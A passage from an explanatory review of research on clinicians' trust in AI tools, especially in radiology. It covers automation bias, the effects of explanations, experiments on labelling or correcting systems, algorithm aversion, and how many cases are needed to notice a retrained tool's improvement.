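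If the map improved calibration, physicians should have trusted good outlines more and bad ones less. Duan and colleagues could have compared ratings for the ten good, ten middling and ten poor outlines they chose, but their published averages combine all three groups. The map highlighted the faulty area in four of the five cases where the outline was clearly wrong, but this doesn't show that physicians acted on the warning.

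Residents' trust rose by 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 for the most senior physicians. There were three people at each level, so the difference could reflect individual variation. If the difference is real, it is a reason for some caution, because inexperienced readers are often the most easily misled by wrong AI output.

Researchers are trying similar displays in breast screening. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system, presented at the RSNA's conference, that indicates how reliable the AI's interpretation is. The system was associated with a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. These accuracy figures don't show whether a radiologist who sees a warning will look more carefully.

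### Do explanations raise trust?

Like the Dutch and Chinese results, the wider research on explanations is mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that they could raise or lower it depending on the type. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complicated or contradictory ones could lower it.

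The five-out-of-ten result is weaker support than it sounds because all the studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had only two physicians. They also measured different things. One used radiologists' confidence in their own answers as a stand-in for trust, while another asked 295 Taiwanese physicians whether they intended to use AI. In the second study, physicians who found a tool understandable were more inclined to trust it, but they may also have found it easier to understand because they already liked it.

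The largest imaging experiment in the review, by Gaube and colleagues, found that marking the relevant area of an X-ray had little effect on trust. The team gave 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians chest X-rays with advice, and marked some of the X-rays. The marks made the non-radiologists more accurate but did not significantly help the radiologists, and neither group became noticeably more confident in its diagnoses. In a study of chemotherapy prescribing, also in the review, clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot wrong recommendations.

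Later experiments have used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models can write a plausible argument for almost any diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of AI advice. Those who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

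Better advice may account for part of that gain. The model's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it explained its steps and in 75% when it did not. If both groups had always copied the model, the group shown explanations would therefore have scored five percentage points higher, even if they had ignored the reasoning. The experiment measured accuracy and how often radiologists followed advice, so it cannot show whether the reasoning changed their trust.

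Well-written reasoning can also lead readers to accept wrong suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study from Seoul in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with help from a large language model. Better reasoning lowered the odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion by 21%, but raised the odds that they would accept a wrong one by 71%. In one case, the model's reasoning for the wrong type of chest tumour was persuasive, and four of five readers accepted it. In another, three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five were right after seeing the model's suggestion. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

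The study also involved a kind of clinician contribution, although it didn't change the model. One version of the AI received images and was right 27% of the time, while the other received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. The second version also used a newer model, so the descriptions may account for only part of the difference. The readers did not write the descriptions for their own use, and the experiment did not test whether doing so would have made them trust the AI more.

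### How more trust can produce worse decisions

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, helps show why researchers should not treat a higher trust rating as a success. A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would classify 32 of those 40 mammograms correctly. A reader who accepted all the correct suggestions and corrected half of the wrong ones would get 34 right. A reader who trusted the AI enough to copy it every time would get only 28 right, but would probably give the highest rating of the three on a trust questionnaire.

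*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 81.3% when it was correct. Inexperienced readers had similar accuracy when the suggestion was wrong.

The experiment is especially relevant to retrained tools because it began with ten correct suggestions. A radiologist using a newly improved version may see a similar run of good results and start checking less. Since all the participants saw those ten suggestions, the experiment cannot show how much they added to the effect. But if visible improvement raises trust, it could also make the remaining errors more dangerous, and contributors proud of the tool might be slower to notice them.

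*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study, also found automation bias, although false AI findings did not sway very experienced readers. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 readings with AI and 18 without it.

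Readers may also resist the AI's error in their diagnosis but follow it in their recommendation for the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation in which residents sometimes saw wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct diagnostic category, they still changed their recommendation to match the AI's error. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3%. Researchers who recorded only the diagnosis would have missed much of the AI's influence.

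A hospital also cannot rely on radiologists' preferences to find the safest way to present AI results. *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of displaying AI findings on chest X-rays and found that radiologists performed best with a display other than their favourite. A hospital that chose a display from a satisfaction survey could have missed more nodules.

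## Experiments in which users label data or correct the system

In some experiments, participants labelled images for a system or corrected its mistakes, and researchers then asked how much they trusted it. The clinicians in the reader studies did not do this work. These experiments are the closest experimental evidence on contributing data, but the participants were mostly lay people, many of them online workers paid to do short tasks. The material was everyday, such as photographs of faces and emails about sport. The systems did not learn from the participants during the session, although the researchers often said they did. Giving a system feedback lowered trust in one experiment, raised it in another and made no clear difference overall in four more.

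### Correcting boxes around faces

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports the most discouraging result for the proposal that contributing data increases trust. The researchers showed 153 online workers in the United States 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30. They had drawn boxes around the human faces by hand but presented them as the output of a face detector. In 18 of the photographs, they introduced errors by leaving a face unboxed or putting a box around something else.

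About half the participants corrected these errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers afterwards.

For some people in each group, the detector's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds. For others, it stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. The researchers expected people to trust the detector more if they saw it improve after their corrections, and less if it did not. They drew on earlier research on human teams, in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it.

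The participants who corrected boxes trusted the detector less than the others did, whether it improved, stayed the same or got worse. They also thought it was less accurate. The gap in trust was modest, a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary).

When the system's accuracy appeared to rise, participants noticed, and they were more confident that it was using their corrections properly than participants who saw no change. They still did not trust the system more than people who had contributed nothing. One possible reason is that everyone had seen the same 18 errors by the time they rated their trust.

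Participants rated three statements: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. The statements did not cover whether participants would depend on the system, and participants did not have to make any decisions with its help. The experiment therefore measured their opinion of the detector more than trust in the strict sense.

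Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them more memorable. Participants could pass quickly over photographs the detector got right, but had to work on those it got wrong. Someone who spent 2 seconds on each of the 72 correct photographs and 10 seconds on each of the 18 wrong ones would spend 56% of the time on errors, although errors made up only 20% of the photographs. Anyone who judged the detector by how the session felt would then rate it too low. Participants may also have rated the system lower because they found correcting it a nuisance. The researchers did not test what people remembered, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

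### Whether people think the system is learning

The participants who corrected boxes differed from the others in two ways. They did more work on the errors, and they believed that the system was learning from them. Some may have trusted it less because they expected more from a system that learns. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), published by the same team in July 2026, reports three further experiments, the first of which separated the effects of these two differences.

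Experiment 1 had 107 participants and used the same kind of task, with accuracy held at 80%. Some participants only marked photographs right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. Within each group, the team told some participants that the system was updating itself from their answers and the rest that it was not. Those told it was updating gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 7 when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, so the pretence was only moderately convincing.

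Telling people that the system was learning did not significantly change any of the results. People who corrected boxes viewed the system's change during the session more negatively, but they did not trust the system significantly less.

The paper's abstract gives a different impression, stating that correction lowered both trust and perceived accuracy whether or not the system improved. This describes the 2020 experiment, since the system's accuracy never changed in Experiment 1. Even the effect on people's view of how the system had changed was barely statistically significant, and the effect on their estimates of its accuracy narrowly missed significance.

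Experiment 1 is also not a fully independent check, because the team reused data for two of its four groups from the 2020 experiment, which had already found an effect. One reused group had only marked photographs and had heard nothing about the system learning, while the other had corrected boxes and believed the system was learning. New participants made up the other two groups. Each side of the main comparison combined one reused group with one new group, so any general difference between the 2020 participants and the later ones should largely cancel out.

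The loss of trust did not reappear even with those groups included. This is a reason to doubt it, but not a strong one, because an experiment with 107 people would miss an effect as large as the one in 2020 about a third of the time.

### Correcting a text classifier

In Experiments 2 and 3, participants checked software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each answer. This time the team used a real classifier but deliberately weakened it, for example by making it treat "hardware" as a history word. Its accuracy was 80% throughout.

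One group reviewed the answers without expecting the system to learn from them. A second group corrected the answers, and a third corrected them and also changed the list of important words. The team told the second and third groups that the system was learning, though again it was not. Experiment 3 repeated Experiment 2 with computer science students and varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had affected the results.

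| Experiment | Participants | Task | Effect of correction on trust | How accurate people thought the system was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 online workers | Faces | Lowered it | Lower among those who corrected it |
| 2026, Experiment 1 | 107 online workers | Faces | Not significant | Fell over the rounds in all groups |
| 2026, Experiment 2 | 144 online workers | Text | Not significant | Rose over the rounds in all groups |
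| 2026, Experiment 3 | 94 students | Text | Not significant | Rose over the rounds in all groups |

Correcting the text classifier also did not significantly change how accurate people thought it was or how relevant they found its highlighted words. The trust analysis in Experiment 3 seems to include all 104 recruits, although the team reports excluding ten for inaccurate answers. Including those ten is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

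In the three 2026 experiments, accuracy never changed, yet people thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, as the last column of the table shows. Radiologists who say a tool has improved since they began sending in cases could be making the same mistake, so a hospital that asks contributors whether a tool has got better may get misleading answers.

### Right answers and matters of opinion

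Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between the face and text results to whether the feedback is objective or subjective. The location of a face in a photograph is a matter of fact, so correcting a box means fixing a faulty system's mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history. Someone who changes that list may feel that they are teaching the system their own judgment, which is more rewarding than fixing mistakes.

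This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. The team acknowledges that it never varied how subjective the feedback was while keeping the task the same. The text task also differed from the face task in other ways. It had half as many items per round, took longer, and showed people some of the system's reasoning, which could have affected their opinion.

The results from the middle group in the text experiments count against the explanation. These participants corrected the classifier's answers, and every passage clearly belonged to one of two subjects. They were correcting objective errors, like the people who redrew boxes, but they did not trust the system significantly less than those who gave no feedback. Perhaps choosing the other subject takes too little effort, compared with redrawing a box, to reduce trust. If so, effort matters more than whether the question has a right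 answer.

There may also be less to explain than the paper's abstract suggests. Correcting the system had no significant effect on trust in any of the three 2026 experiments, including the one with faces. The clear difference between faces and text was in how people's estimates of the system's accuracy changed over the session. With each type of material, those estimates changed in the same direction whether or not people had corrected anything.

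### When feedback raised trust

Correcting objective errors can even be associated with higher trust. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to imagine sorting their boss's emails into hockey and baseball with the help of a classifier. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, one with a classifier that was right on 15 of 20 emails and the other with one that was right on 18 of 20.

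Some participants gave the classifier no feedback, some confirmed or corrected each answer, and some named three words it should look for. Half the participants also saw the three words that had most influenced each answer.

With the weaker classifier, people who gave either kind of feedback trusted it more than people who gave none. The emails had right answers, and participants knew them. When asked separately what each email was about, they answered correctly 91% of the time, wrongly 1% of the time, and "not sure" the rest. This suggests that correcting objective errors does not reliably lower trust.

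Timing may explain why the two studies' results differed. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the classifier would learn from their feedback after the last email, and then asked how far they would trust it. So participants rated a system they expected to improve and had not yet seen fail again. The people who corrected boxes around faces had watched the detector keep making mistakes through two supposed updates. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because correction also lowered trust among those who saw the face detector improve.

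Another result suggests that hope played a part. Compared with people who gave no feedback, people who named important words thought the weaker classifier was less accurate but trusted it more. Paying closer attention to its errors may have lowered their opinion of its current performance, while the chance to fix those errors may have made them more willing to use it.

When the researchers applied each person's feedback to the classifier after the experiment, its accuracy improved, as the participants had hoped. Corrected answers raised the weaker classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6% on average, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. The stronger classifier improved less, from 94.4% to 95.1% with corrected answers and 95.8% with suggested words. The weaker one had learned from only 16 emails, so another 20 more than doubled its training data. Radiologists who contribute to a mature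 commercial product are more like the participants with the stronger classifier, since they are likely to notice less improvement the better the tool already is.

Almost half of the participants who gave the weaker classifier no feedback still expected it to do better on new emails, and some believed that such software improves simply by being used. Radiologists may not make this mistake, but hospitals should still tell them whether a tool learns from corrections, because most approved tools use a fixed model.

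With the stronger classifier, feedback had no clear effect on trust overall. But people who had to name important words without seeing which words the classifier relied on trusted it less than people who neither named words nor saw the classifier's. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why the system needs it and how best to help.

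In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) had made a similar argument about active learning. The software tends to select cases for labelling where the model is uncertain and probably wrong, and the labeller usually cannot see the model's answer or the reasons for it. They proposed letting people see and correct both.

Correcting a model's reasons matters most when it gets the right answer for the wrong reason. A model might, for instance, recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors had inserted to treat it. A radiologist who only labels the X-ray would confirm the answer and leave the fault in place. Teso and Kersting's system would let the radiologist mark the drain as irrelevant. The software would then create extra training examples with that part of the image altered, to teach the model not to depend on it. The radiologist would also learn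 something about when to distrust the model, although discovering such a fault could reasonably lower their trust.

### Labelling images before using a system

Much of the work that developers ask of radiologists is labelling images for a model that they have never used, rather than correcting a tool on their screen. Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang (2021), in *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems*, studied something similar with 35 people aged 18 to 35 and images of roads. Each participant labelled images for four supposed driving assistants:

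- For one, they picked out the images that showed a requested object, such as a stop sign.
- For another, they also drew boxes around the requested objects.
- For another, they typed the names of whatever objects they thought relevant.
- For the last, they drew boxes around whatever they thought relevant and named each object.

Participants also saw a fifth assistant, which had supposedly finished its training, and looked through the images used to train it. At the end, the researchers asked participants which assistant they would trust most in a self-driving car. Eighteen of the 35 (51%) chose the one for which they had freely drawn boxes. If they had chosen at random, about seven would have picked it.

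This is some of the most favourable evidence for the proposal, but the researchers trained no model, so participants never saw an assistant recognise anything or make a mistake. They measured trust with that single question, which shows how participants ranked the five assistants but not how much they trusted any of them.

Contributing labels was also not enough to improve people's opinions. When participants typed the names of objects without drawing boxes, they rated that assistant about as capable as the already trained one. Only drawing boxes freely made a clear difference, and participants may simply have reasoned that more precise and varied data would produce a better model. They were also more confident that this assistant would recognise kinds of road sign that the researchers had not asked them to label for the first two, which was reasonable because they had been free to label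 such signs this time.

If people were judging the quality of the data, the effect may not depend on their having supplied it. Telling radiologists that experienced colleagues had carefully outlined every lesion might have a similar effect. The experiment did not test this, since no group was told about someone else's careful labelling.

### Control over results, algorithms and inputs

Some researchers give people control over a system without asking them for data. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to predict the test scores of 20 students and paid a bonus that depended on accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, but they knew its predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

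Only 32% of people chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points. In a second experiment with 816 people, the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. The share who chose the model was 71% with a limit of 10 points, 71% with 5 points and 68% with 2 points, compared with 47% when they could not adjust it. People who could adjust the model also made better predictions on average, because more of them used it.

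This effect has held up reasonably well. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people who predicted demand for rental bikes. Of those who could make limited adjustments to the model, 73.9% chose it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not adjust it. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference to their choice.

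These measures are stronger than a trust questionnaire because people had money at stake. But adjusting an answer is very different from supplying data. Someone who adjusts an answer changes one result, sees the change at once and leaves the model as it was. A radiologist who supplies a case may affect thousands of later results, including those of strangers, but has no control over any particular one. Radiologists can also usually overrule a detection tool already, like the people who could adjust the predictions, so a hospital cannot expect a similar rise in use from giving them that right. Triage software may be an exception if it reorders the worklist and nobody can change the order.

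The workshop paper *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* calls this kind of control "outcome control" and distinguishes it from "process control", a say in how developers build the tool. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared the two in experiments with online participants. Letting people choose the model's training algorithm reduced their aversion to the model, but letting them choose its input factors (the kinds of information it considers) did not. People with both kinds of control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one.

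Choosing input factors is closer to designing the tool than to contributing data. In radiology, it could mean deciding whether a model should consider a patient's age or earlier scans, whereas someone who contributes another 100 mammograms gives the model more examples of the same kind of information. Choosing the training algorithm is even further from what most radiologists would do, although those who help a hospital choose between products make a somewhat similar decision. The results therefore show that some ways of involving people in building a model have little effect, but they don't show that supplying cases would fail to raise trust. Cheng and Chouldechova only partly reproduced the earlier findings on outcome control, and had trouble getting consistent results.

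### The pride of having built something

The IKEA effect is people's tendency to value an object more if they assembled it themselves. *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023) found that people felt more empathy for a small robot after building it from a LEGO kit. The paper also describes an experiment by Sun and Sundar in which people thought better of a robot if they had set it up themselves. Feelings of ownership and accomplishment contributed to their better opinion of the robot, while the trouble of setting it up had the opposite effect.

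A radiologist can feel empathy for a tool without trusting it, and can be fond of it and still check everything it does. In another experiment that Tsumura and Yamada describe, letting people customise a chatbot had no direct effect on their trust in it. Contributors to a medical model also have less to be proud of than someone who has built a robot, because they cannot identify the part they made. If the effect occurs in radiology, it is more likely among a few people who build a tool for their own department than among hundreds who each send a company some scans.

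### Which results should carry over to radiology

The face experiments are most relevant to errors that a radiologist recognises at once, such as a mark on the scar from an old operation. In the earlier mammography example, 1,000 screening exams produced about 100 false alerts and only 4 or 5 correct ones. Radiologists who had to delete every false mark would make more than 20 deletions for each cancer the tool found. The nearly 900 healthy exams that it correctly left unmarked would require no action and leave little impression. If correcting errors does make them more memorable, radiologists would form a worse opinion of the tool than participants in the face task formed of theirs, since those participants had to correct only one photograph in five.

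But radiologists know that cancer is rare among screened women and may expect many false alerts. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which experts were more likely than novices to judge a system by how accurate its outputs were. Participants in Honeycutt's study had to correct every error, whereas hospitals often let radiologists decide whether to report one. People who choose to send in corrections may resent the work less.

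Radiologists make other corrections without yet knowing the right answer. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot is cancer, but the result comes later, and usually only if someone was worried enough to order the test. A radiologist who deletes the tool's mark and sends the patient home will generally record the mark as an error. If the mark was correct, the radiologist may find out only when the cancer appears on a later scan, or never.

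The experiments provide very little evidence about how people respond when they correct a system and then discover that it was right. Participants could easily see whether a box contained a face, and almost always knew whether an email was about hockey, so they rarely, if ever, made this discovery. For radiologists, it could be a good reason to trust a tool more. A hospital that collects corrections could make such discoveries more likely by telling contributors the results of later biopsies and follow-up scans, including those that prove the contributor wrong. This would also keep some wrong labels out of the training data.

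Lesion borders are largely a matter of judgement, so the team's two explanations lead to different predictions about them. If people lose trust because they are fixing objective errors, radiologists should be able to redraw the edge of a tumour without trusting the tool less, and they might even enjoy teaching it their own style. If people lose trust because of the time and attention they give to errors, redrawing a complicated outline should reduce trust more than deleting a false mark. The second prediction seems somewhat more likely, because the text experiments required no laborious drawing, and people who corrected clear errors with little effort did not lose trust.

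It would also be hard to give radiologists in a large department the pleasure of teaching a tool their own style. If 40 radiologists contribute equally to a shared model, each supplies only 2.5% of the new outlines. A radiologist who prefers tight borders could correct the tool for months and find that its outlines still look like everyone else's.

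## Experiments in which users watch a system improve

Contributors can respond to an improvement only if they notice it or someone tells them about it. In several experiments, people watched a forecasting system get better, saw an AI's progress in graphs or pictures, or were told that an algorithm could learn. They generally became more willing to use the system, or at least had a weaker preference for humans over it. But they had contributed nothing to these systems, and the forecasters saw the right answer after every practice case, which radiologists seldom do. A radiologist would have to check about 900 cases before an update and 900 after it to reliably detect a five-percentage-point gain in accuracy. Most contributors would therefore learn of such a gain only if someone measured it and showed them the result.

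### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

The best-known evidence that seeing errors puts people off algorithms comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well past business students had done. A statistical model also made predictions about the same students.

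Three groups of participants began with a practice round covering 15 students. One group saw how their own forecasts turned out, one saw how the model's did, and one saw both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

The model predicted more accurately than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and human ones, 83% saw the model do better. These people still chose the model less often than people who had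 never seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference could be due to chance.

In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

Some of the loss of confidence was justified. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, and it actually got 6. Seeing the results made people's opinion of the model more accurate but their bets worse, partly because they still overestimated their own accuracy. They expected to get about 9 states exactly right, while people actually got about 2. Similarly, whether a radiologist should follow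 a tool depends on the radiologist's skill at the task as well as the tool's accuracy.

People may also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly when its use is new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, asked 594 people to judge an admissions officer or an algorithm that had missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying the mistake was on a scale from 1 to 6. When human officers were the usual method, the algorithm's mistake averaged 5.0 and the officer's 4.2. When an algorithm had done the job for ten years, the averages were 4.9 and 4.6. Radiologists may therefore become more forgiving of AI errors as AI becomes routine, even if the tools stay the same. A hospital that found higher trust two years into a data contribution scheme would have to rule out this effect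 before crediting the scheme.

### Watching an adviser get better

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers now dispute whether people avoid algorithms by default. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) found no general aversion, but people relied less on software after seeing it make mistakes, unless it was improving.

The 452 online participants imagined managing a call centre and estimated how many calls would come in on a given day. They did eight practice rounds and a ninth for a bonus. Some received advice during practice, from either an "industry expert" or "prediction software", and learned the true number of calls after each round. Others received advice only in the ninth round.

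The human and software advisers gave identical practice estimates. One version of each adviser made errors of around 5.5% throughout. The other version started with an error of 12.0%, which shrank every round until it reached 4.5%. The steady and improving advisers were equally accurate in the last practice round, but the improving one was slightly worse over all eight rounds, with an average error of 6.3%.

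In the ninth round, participants made an estimate, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. Berger and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice. For example, someone who first guessed 5,000 calls, saw advice of 6,000 and changed their answer to 5,400 had moved 40% of the way.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Reliance on the human expert | Reliance on the software |
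|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Steady errors | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Shrinking errors | 54.9% | 63.6% |

When errors stayed steady, people relied less on the software than on the human, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. When errors shrank, reliance on the two did not differ significantly. People relied significantly more on familiar software that improved than on familiar software that did not, which is the clearest comparison for a retrained tool.

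This is the best experimental support for the idea that seeing a tool improve makes people use it more. The experiment measured behaviour, with a little money at stake, and the improving software was no more accurate overall than the steady software. But the improving software made smaller errors in the sixth and seventh rounds. Participants may have given more weight to the latest rounds, which would be sensible, without caring whether the software could learn.

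Relying more on the software was also not always better. In a trial run, people working alone had an average error of 5.5%, the same as the steady adviser. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them works best. By that standard, people who had never seen the software relied on it too much, and those who had seen its steady errors relied on it only somewhat too little.

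Berger's result is more encouraging than that of the 2020 face-detection experiment, in which people who had corrected the system did not regain trust in it when it appeared to improve. Berger's participants watched the software improve without having to correct its mistakes. The measures also differed, since Berger's study measured reliance and the face-detection experiment measured opinions of the system.

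The software's improvement was unusually easy to see because its error fell by more than 60% within eight rounds, without a setback. A radiology tool with a locked model changes only when it is updated, perhaps months apart, and an update may make it worse at some cases. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how badly a system can perform at first before people give up on it.

### Hearing that a system can learn

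People seem to judge algorithms harshly partly because they believe algorithms cannot learn. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare a model with a human forecaster on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal and higher scores favoured the human. Average ratings were 3.7 to 3.9 for learning from mistakes and 3.6 to 3.9 for getting better with practice. Participants rated the model as better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently.

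In seven preregistered experiments, reported in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to trust and choose it.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,167 people did financial or healthcare tasks for money. They used algorithms with a "learning" label more than algorithms without one, so the label alone may be enough to increase use. Once the advice's accuracy had improved beyond a certain point, use of the labelled algorithms also rose faster, so people were responding to performance as well as to the label.

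These findings make it harder to attribute any rise in trust to contributing data. When a hospital asks radiologists for cases, it also implies that the tool can learn, and that alone may raise their trust.

The message also has to be true, and most approved radiology tools do not learn between updates. A hospital could say, for example, that the company plans to retrain the tool next spring and will release the new version if it passes testing, rather than saying that the tool is learning.

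### Seeing progress in graphs and pictures

Graphs can show a change that would take months to notice at work. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study and four experiments with 905 people in the UK. In three of the experiments, participants rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend hiring a person or using an AI for a job. The job was tattoo design, and one experiment also included law, logistics and sales.

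Each candidate either performed steadily well or started lower and rose to the same level. Across the three experiments, improvement reduced participants' preference for humans over AI by an average of 0.79 points, with an uncertainty range from 0.29 to 1.28.

The experiments do not consistently show that people like AI more when it improves. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were for a candidate that improved than for one that was good all along, calculated from the published results.

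| Participants and material | Change for AI | Change for humans | Fall in preference for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 people, pictures of tattoos | −0.95 | −1.29 | 0.34 (could be chance) |
| 195 people, graphs for four jobs | +0.88 | +0.19 | 0.69 |
| 391 people, tattoo pictures or graphs | +0.43 | −0.75 | 1.18 |

In the first experiment, people liked an improving AI less than a steady one, and the gap between humans and AI narrowed only because improvement lowered the ratings of humans even more. In the last experiment, most of the narrowing again came from lower ratings for humans. Only the experiment with four jobs clearly suggests that a record of improvement raises people's opinion of the AI itself.

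People had good reason to prefer the steady candidates, who had been better than the improving ones in the past and were just as good now. A retrained tool differs because it should end up better than it started. But its record still includes the weaker version, and a chart of its progress may make some radiologists wonder what that version missed.

The participants were also recommending a candidate they would never work with, so their answers are closer to acceptance than to trust or reliance. Radiologists would see such a graph after forming an opinion of the tool from daily use. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested ways to present AI advice, including a chart of the AI's performance. People who trusted the AI most at the start tended to trust it less after using it with the chart. Across the displays, people who started with moderate trust were more likely to gain trust.

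That could mean that contact with the system gave both groups a more realistic view. It could also be regression to the mean. Someone who gives an unusually high rating once will probably give a lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. To tell whether figures improve calibration, researchers would need to compare people's trust with how often the AI was right.

### How many cases reveal a gain

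Suppose retraining raises a tool's accuracy from 80% to 85%. A radiologist checks 100 cases with the old version and 100 with the new one, and learns the correct answer to each. On average, the old version will get 80 right and the new one 85, but either batch may contain more hard cases than usual.

The standard error measures how much the difference between the two batches typically varies by chance. Here it is √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 5.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point gain. About one in five radiologists would see no gain or even a decline.

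Chance can also make a tool seem to improve when it hasn't. If retraining had no effect and accuracy stayed at 80%, about one in five contributors would still see an apparent gain of five points or more. A contributor's impression of the new version, good or bad, may therefore be due only to chance.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. By that standard, detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15)/0.05², or about 900, cases in each period. A radiologist who read 50 suitable exams a week would have to keep count of the results for 18 weeks with each version.

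In practice, it would take longer, because radiologists often don't learn the right answer and the mix of patients may change between the two periods. People who ignore an algorithm's advice also miss chances to learn how accurate it is, according to a study summarised in Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*. The radiologists who distrust a tool most are therefore the least likely to notice that it has improved. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research by Lu and Yin in which people who got little feedback on an AI's performance fell back on rules of thumb, which led some to rely on it too much and others too little.

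Radiologists would notice a drop in false alerts far more easily than an improvement in finding rare cancers. If retraining cuts a screening tool's false alerts from 10 to 5 per 100 exams, about 430 exams before retraining and 430 after would be enough to detect the change. Radiologists also recognize many false alerts immediately.

A department can detect an improvement that is too small for its individual radiologists to notice. If 40 radiologists pooled their results, each would need to supply only about 23 cases per period. The department could do better by running both versions on the same stored exams, as the makers of the lung disease tool Fibresolve did with 300 patients, because this removes chance differences between the two groups of patients. If the new version was right on 7% of cases that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 2% that the old one got right, about 280 exams would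 be enough to detect the same five-point gain.

Most contributors could not detect a modest gain from their own experience, so they would need to see measured results. Berger and colleagues likewise suggest that companies regularly report to users how a system's performance has changed. But these reports work just as well for radiologists who supplied no cases. If measured improvement is what raises trust, contributing data matters only because it may produce that improvement.

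### When news of an improvement raises trust too far

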